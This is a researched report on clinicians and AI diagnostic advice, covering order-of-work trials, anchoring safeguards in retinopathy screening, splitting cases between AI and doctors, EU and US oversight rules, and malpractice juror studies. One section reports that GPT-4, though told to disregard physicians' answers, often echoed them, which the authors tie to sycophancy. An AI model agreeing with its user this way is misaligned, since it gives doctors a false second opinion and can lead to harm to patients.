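*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of work with 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues had also used in their 2023 trial of GPT-4. This time the researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to work with a doctor.

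In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw GPT-4's possible diagnoses and next steps before giving their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using their usual references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the software and kept or revised those answers. In both groups, GPT-4 could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and commented on each one.

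| Who answered | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with their usual references | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it cannot rule out a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

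The AI-first group did score higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These answers most affect a patient's care, but they account for only four of the 19 points for each case, so the difference is about a third of a point per case. The groups scored almost the same on the rest, which covered the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each.

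The top row of the table comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so the rise from 75% to 82% includes any improvement those physicians would have made by simply reconsidering a case. The AI-first group gave no earlier answers, so a second attempt cannot explain its higher score.

Deciding first didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice. After they consulted GPT-4, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, by one point in 11 of them. The trial had no planted errors and GPT-4 usually gave good answers, so it provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

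The AI-second group took about 11.5 minutes per case and the AI-first group 10.5, a difference that could be due to chance. However, six physicians in the AI-second group had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the AI-second group took 92 seconds longer per case, a statistically significant difference.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer first

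Another weakness of the AI-second order was that GPT-4 received the physician's answers along with the case. The researchers had told it to disregard them, but its list of diagnoses still often contained all three of the physician's. Its next steps completely overlapped with the physician's in 52% of the sampled AI-second cases, compared with 24% of the AI-first cases.

Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. A second opinion is much less useful if it depends on the first.

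The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers examined only 29 cases from each group, after the trial had ended. The comparison is also strange. The AI-first physicians saw GPT-4's five diagnoses before writing their own three, yet all three were on GPT-4's list in only 3% of cases, far fewer than one would expect if the physicians had relied heavily on it.

Hospitals could avoid the problem by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer. The software could save its answer, show it after the doctor has committed to hers, and then compare the two. A written instruction to ignore the doctor's opinion is evidently not enough.

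This weakness also makes the trial's main result harder to interpret. The AI-second group may have done slightly worse on the final decisions because physicians defended answers they had already given, or because GPT-4 gave worse advice after seeing those answers. If the second explanation is right, saving GPT-4's answer before it sees the physician's could remove the disadvantage of having physicians decide first.

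### More deference with the same accuracy

The main evidence for deciding first comes from the skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to see the AI output before or after giving their own answer. Everyone answered twice to keep the effort equal. People in the AI-first groups reconsidered each image with the AI output hidden.

Final accuracy was about the same whether or not people saw the AI output first, for both lay people and primary care physicians. But those who saw it first were more likely to be fully deferential, meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the fully deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who saw an LLM's written reasons.

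The 19-point figure is less reliable than it seems. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight groups, about 19 in each, so it represents only three or four people. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for deciding first, which seems too strong. Zewe describes a version of deciding first that the experiments did not test, in which the doctor states a diagnosis and the AI then suggests others to consider.

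People can defer more without becoming less accurate, because deferring helps when the AI is right and they would have been wrong. The AI was right about 83% of the time in the lay experiment and 79% in the physician experiment, so the gains from deferring could roughly cancel the losses.

Buçinca and colleagues' figures show how the net effect of cognitive forcing depends on the AI's error rate. Their overall results imply that, when the AI was right, participants chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, overall accuracy at other error rates would be as follows.

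| Share of AI suggestions that are wrong | Accuracy with an immediate suggestion | Accuracy with cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 66% | 63% |
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 56% | 57% |
| 40% | 46% | 51% |

The two are equal when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time (5 / (5 + 19)). This is a rough estimate for lay people choosing food, and the true figure for a clinical tool could be very different. Like the earlier break-even rates for mammography, the estimate doesn't account for the possibility that people may check an AI less when it rarely errs, or for some errors being worse than others.

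An AI's accuracy can also change which patients benefit. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases less accurately on dark skin than on light skin. The gap shrank when the physicians used an AI that was right 84% of the time and widened when they used one that was right 47% of the time.

A hospital might ask doctors for their own assessment before showing them the AI's output, but only where the AI is often wrong. For example, if a sepsis tool works well for most adults but poorly for patients having chemotherapy, the software could hide the score for those patients until the doctor has recorded an assessment. No trial in clinicians seems to have tested such a rule.

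### What ophthalmologists think

Bach and colleagues interviewed seven ophthalmologists about whether they would accept measures like these in daily practice, and observed three of them at work. Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark has used an AI since 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software outlines small bleeds and bulges in the blood vessels and marks each image green, yellow or red according to how many it finds.

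The colours influenced most of the doctors, including some who said they distrusted the software. When all of a patient's images were green, they spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One doctor recalled a green image that contained a large tumour. The developers had not trained the software to find tumours, so it had not malfunctioned, but a doctor who speeds up because of a green label is less likely to find one.

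The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype with three measures against anchoring.

| Measure | How it works | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hear the story first | The software hides the colours until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis | Doctors lose the time that the colours save |
| Decision justification | A doctor who finds something abnormal must write down why before seeing the AI output | It repeats what they already write in the patient's record |
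| Consider the opposite | If the doctor finds nothing but the AI does, the software shows what it found | It can feel as if the AI is correcting the doctor |

Time was the main concern, and even a doctor who liked the prototype said that "efficiency is king today." Each patient has ten images, so spending 15 seconds on each image instead of 5 would add about 100 seconds for a patient whose images are all green, or 50 minutes in a session with 30 such patients. The patients wait at the hospital for their results, and the doctors have an hour to finish each screening.

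Three of the six thought the measures would improve accuracy but slow them down. The other three doubted that their diagnoses could become more accurate. All six thought the measures could help inexperienced colleagues learn. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which group was right.

Four of the doctors expected "consider the opposite" to be the most useful. It takes little time because it interrupts them only when the AI has found something they have not. But it would not have helped with the tumour, because the AI had found nothing there. Hiding the colours might have helped, since the doctor would have examined the image without seeing a reassuring green label. Hiding the colours therefore protects best against omission errors, but it also takes away most of the time saved.

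Bach and colleagues suggest using such measures only periodically. If the software hid the colours for a random tenth of patients, doctors would lose much less time, and the hospital could compare their findings with and without the colours. The other nine-tenths of patients would benefit only if doctors stayed more alert when the colours were shown.

### Giving AI and clinicians separate work

If clinicians combine AI advice with their own judgement badly, hospitals could ask them to do so less often. The large chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues pointed in this direction, since its authors favoured leaving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol made a similar proposal in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

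- **AI first:** the AI does an early part of the work, such as summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

"AI first" means something different here than in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI and the physician worked on the same diagnosis. If an AI only summarises the record, it gives the radiologist no diagnosis to anchor on. It can still mislead the radiologist by leaving out an important fact or repeating an error in the record.

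Hospitals could combine different ways of dividing work between doctors and AI. Rajpurkar suggests that a trauma centre might let AI review chest X-rays first overnight and have doctors go first when teaching trainees. He and Topol want pilot programmes to test these divisions of work in real clinics, and a way to certify AI systems for clinical work.

The Swedish MASAI trial already used a mild form of case allocation. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

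In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and others go further, arguing that AI alone may soon provide better care in some areas than physicians with AI. *Medical Economics* quotes their claim that using humans to correct a consistently superior AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

Doctors using an AI can make more errors than the AI would alone. In the melanoma study by Wies and colleagues, the doctors would have made fewer errors by always copying the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, physicians with AI did not score significantly lower than GPT-4 alone. The cases in that trial were complete written descriptions, and an AI may do less well when it has to ask the questions itself.

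Physicians have also objected to the essay. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) sets out both positions. Patients' wishes matter, but they don't determine which arrangement causes fewer errors. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases his caution on medicine's decades of trying to improve the quality of care.

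Deciding which cases the AI should handle is difficult in practice. Xu and colleagues found examples in which the AI did better on subtle signs of disease, while people did better on images with unusual features. This suggests a sensible way to divide the cases, but someone has to recognise the unusual ones before sending them to a clinician. If the AI does the sorting, it may have high confidence in the cases it handles worst and fail to pass them on.

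### Errors in cases nobody reads

Under case allocation, an AI might clear normal images and pass only the others to a radiologist. If it clears an abnormal image by mistake, no clinician will see the image and catch the mistake, so the hospital may never find out.

Defenders of case allocation can reply that human review is often a weak safeguard. AHRQ notes that the usual arrangement, in which a clinician checks every AI output, assumes that humans review effectively and consistently, which is not always true. A doctor who glances for five seconds at an image the AI has marked green may miss the same tumour the AI missed.

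Hospitals could look for these errors by having clinicians read a random sample of the cleared images, but the sample would have to be large. If an AI cleared 6,000 images a month and was wrong about 12 of them (0.2%), clinicians who read a random 300 would find no errors more than half the time. If they found none, they could be confident only that the error rate was below about 1%, which would allow up to 60 missed cases a month. To show that the rate was no higher than about 0.2%, they would have to read about 1,500 images without finding an error.

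Looking carefully at 1,500 images may still be a better use of clinicians' time than glancing at all 6,000. At the speeds seen in Aalborg, spending 15 seconds on each of the 1,500 would take a little over six hours, while spending five seconds on each of the 6,000 would take more than eight. The clinicians should not know that the AI has cleared the images, and they should look for any disease, including diseases the AI was not built to detect.

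The hospital would learn from the sample how often the AI is wrong, and could then correct the software or take some cases away from it. But clinicians would not check the AI's output for the other 4,500 patients that month, and even a quick check might have caught a few errors. Whether case allocation is safer than having clinicians check everything therefore depends on how many errors quick checks catch, and hospitals would have to measure that before giving up the checks.

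## What do law and liability expect of clinicians who use AI?

The European Union (EU) and the United States both expect clinicians to judge AI advice for themselves. But the EU has postponed its detailed rules on overseeing medical AI until August 2028, and the US is about to drop its main rule on telling clinicians about a model's limits. In experiments, mock jurors judged doctors who missed a disease more harshly if an AI had flagged it. This gives doctors a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong.

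### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, such as most software for diagnosing disease. Three articles of the Act matter most to clinicians. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows them with the latest amendments marked.

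Article 13 requires makers to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The list resembles the "Model Facts" label that Sendak and colleagues proposed.

Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. Makers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

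Article 26 applies to "deployers", such as hospitals, that use a system in their work. They must follow its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A clinician who follows a wrong output does not break Article 14, because its duties fall on the maker. Its goal of making users aware of automation bias is modest, since people can be aware of the bias and still show it. A maker might try to comply by adding a warning to the instructions, but warnings have had mixed results in experiments.

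### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable and the duty to train staff. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Duty | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Makers and hospitals | Applies now, in a weaker form than before |
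| Supply instructions for use (Article 13) | Makers | Postponed to 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Makers | Postponed to 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| Follow the instructions and assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Hospitals | Postponed to 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

High-risk systems that the Act lists by their use, including tools for emergency patient triage, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Medical device law already requires makers to supply instructions for use with AI devices.

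Even in 2028, the new requirements will not apply to every tool. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that its maker never had to design for oversight under Article 14.

The European Commission may also limit some requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for products whose own laws already give equal protection. Medical device law could be one of those laws. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. The requirements it can limit do not include the hospital's duties under Article 26.

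Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required makers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a short course, but nobody knows whether such courses make clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice.

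Article 4 still has the advantage of covering every kind of AI system. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use is probably not a high-risk medical device, even if doctors consult it about patients every day, but the hospital would have to support those doctors' AI literacy.

### Independent review in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

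- It does not analyse medical images or signals, so an AI that reads X-rays is still a device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
- It enables her to review the basis of those recommendations independently.

The last condition is meant to ensure that the clinician does not "rely primarily on any of such recommendations", in the statutory wording that Hooper Lundy reproduces. If she can't review the basis for the recommendations, the software is a device and the FDA can regulate it. Software that meets all the conditions is not regulated as a device, which makes her own review one of the main safeguards.

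According to Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting this condition by stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs in the software or on its label. The software or label should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

Until January 2026, software could avoid FDA device regulation only if it gave a list of options. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list than as a single diagnosis, even though a list offers alternatives.

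The FDA has also changed how it assesses software for time-critical decisions. It used to treat such software as failing the third condition, but now assesses it mainly under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for its recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach remains the same, and notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Deciding how to respond to an alert that a patient may develop sepsis within hours could well be one of them. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is as well as how urgent the decision is.

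The fourth condition depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The experiments on explanations found that a doctor can see the reasons for a wrong recommendation and still accept it. It is also unclear what counts as "the basis" for an LLM's recommendation, since its written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. Covington lists AI among the subjects the new guidance does not cover.

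### The end of the US "model card"

Separate US rules have required some makers to disclose facts about their models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, how well it performs and how its developers validated it.

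HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the list covers unsuitable uses of the tool, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses particular demographic data. The descriptions had to be in plain language but could be behind a link, so a doctor could use a tool without seeing them.

In October 2026, ONC finalised HTI-5, a rule that removes the requirement for source attributes, often called the AI "model card", and the duty on developers to manage the risks of AI tools. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, so the old requirements remain formally in force for a few more weeks.

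ONC argues that the changes together will reduce developers' costs, leave them more time for what hospitals need and increase competition. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the expected savings, but the figure covers 14 deleted certification criteria as well as the model card. Supporters of the change could add that no trial has shown that summaries like the model card improve clinicians' decisions.

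But the summaries were also useful to hospitals. A hospital choosing between two sepsis tools needs to know which patients each maker tested its tool on, and its safety team can read 31 facts more easily than a doctor in the middle of a shift. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts, though small ones may have little power to insist. Makers who want to stay outside device regulation also still have a reason to follow the FDA's advice on labels, which covers some of the same facts.

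### Doctors who disagree with an AI

A malpractice lawsuit usually depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care. US courts have set few precedents on how AI affects this, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. The best-known results come from a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Bettelheim (2026) reported them for Axios in November, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

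In the study, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In three of them, the radiologist had used no AI, an AI that also missed the disease, or an AI that flagged it. The other two repeated the AI versions but added information about how often the AI was wrong.

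The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient, using figures from AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. (AZmed sells radiology AI.)

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI also missed the disease | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the disease | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Some of this extra blame is fair. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag had evidence that a radiologist without AI did not have. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI's flags are right, and most participants had no information about this.

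When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, which removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI. But some participants may have wrongly taken this error rate to mean that the AI was no better than chance. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a flag that is right half the time raises the odds of a bleed 19-fold, and a radiologist should take it very seriously.

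2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants were equally likely to side with the radiologist whether the AI had also missed the disease or she had used no AI. In these cases, having an AI could worsen a radiologist's legal position but did not improve it unless participants saw the AI's error rates.

The participants read short descriptions, whereas a real jury hears witnesses from both sides and discusses the case. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts, but the differences between the versions are better evidence that an AI flag can affect how people assign blame.

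An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues concerned treatment instead of diagnosis. HealthExec reports that 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants favoured physicians who followed the AI even when it turned out to be wrong, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, although legal scholars had argued that doctors who accept nonstandard advice put themselves at risk.

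### The incentive to agree

These results put clinicians in a difficult position. Under the rules, a radiologist should overrule the AI when she judges it to be wrong, but if she does so and is mistaken, the AI's flag becomes evidence against her.

Suppose an AI flags a possible lung cancer on 100 scans and a radiologist, after careful study, believes all 100 flags are false. She is right about 98. If she overrules every flag, two patients have a missed cancer and a record showing that the AI found it. If she orders further tests for everyone, 98 patients have tests they don't need, but few will have grounds to sue. The decision to test should depend on the harm of a late diagnosis and the harm of testing. Fear of a lawsuit adds a reason to test that has nothing to do with the patients' interests.

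Bernstein warns of this kind of "defensive medicine", which can raise costs and make patients anxious.

Fear of liability pushes radiologists to agree with the AI mainly when it flags an abnormality. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow that the AI has not flagged gains little legal protection by not reporting it, since jurors were no more lenient when the AI had also missed the disease. Fear of liability is therefore more likely to cause commission errors, such as unnecessary biopsies, than omission errors.

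A follow-up study suggests that radiologists could protect themselves by reading a scan twice. Bernstein's team used the same brain bleed case to compare a radiologist who read the scan once with one who read it twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found fault after a single reading and 53% after a double one. A hospital would have a similar record of care if its radiologists recorded a finding before seeing the AI output and then looked again. But many radiologists have little time for a second reading.

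### Who should answer for the errors?

Critics argue that oversight rules ask clinicians to catch wrong AI outputs that often mislead even very experienced radiologists in experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, add that current laws do not define what adequate supervision is, how to ensure it is meaningful or what skills overseers need. A regulator might approve a risky tool because a clinician will check it, and the clinician might then take the blame when the check fails.

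Some evidence suggests that people do assign blame this way. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that because people think clinicians control the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator."

Defenders of the rules can argue that clinicians share the duty of oversight with makers and hospitals. The AI Act requires makers to design for oversight and hospitals to give overseers training, authority and support. On this view, a hospital that gives a doctor five seconds to check each image has failed in its own duty, regardless of what the doctor misses. This is a convincing reading of the Act's text, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices and include no test of whether oversight works. Regulators could ask makers to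 measure how often clinicians catch a tool's errors under realistic conditions, and to publish the results.

It makes sense to give each duty to whoever can most easily prevent the error.

| Cause of the error | Who could best prevent it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sepsis score appears before the blood count has arrived | Maker | Display "waiting for blood count" instead of a score |
| The alert threshold suits another hospital's patients | Hospital | Test the tool locally and adjust the threshold |
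| Doctors have too little time to check the outputs | Hospital | Allow more time or give them fewer cases |
| The patient mentions a symptom that is not in the record | Clinician | Take it into account and overrule the output if necessary |

Contracts may shift the cost of errors from one party to another. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that he expects software companies to be in a better position to "immunize themselves from liability." In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets clauses in vendors' contracts about who pays for claims (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

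In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, including some facts that HTI-5 will let makers of certified software withhold.

The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome. Shielding doctors completely from liability would remove the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, but also one reason to check its advice. A narrower rule could protect doctors who examined the patient properly and recorded why they followed or overruled the AI. Courts would then need to know how often the tool was right for similar patients, so they could judge the decision by what the doctor could reasonably have known at the time.
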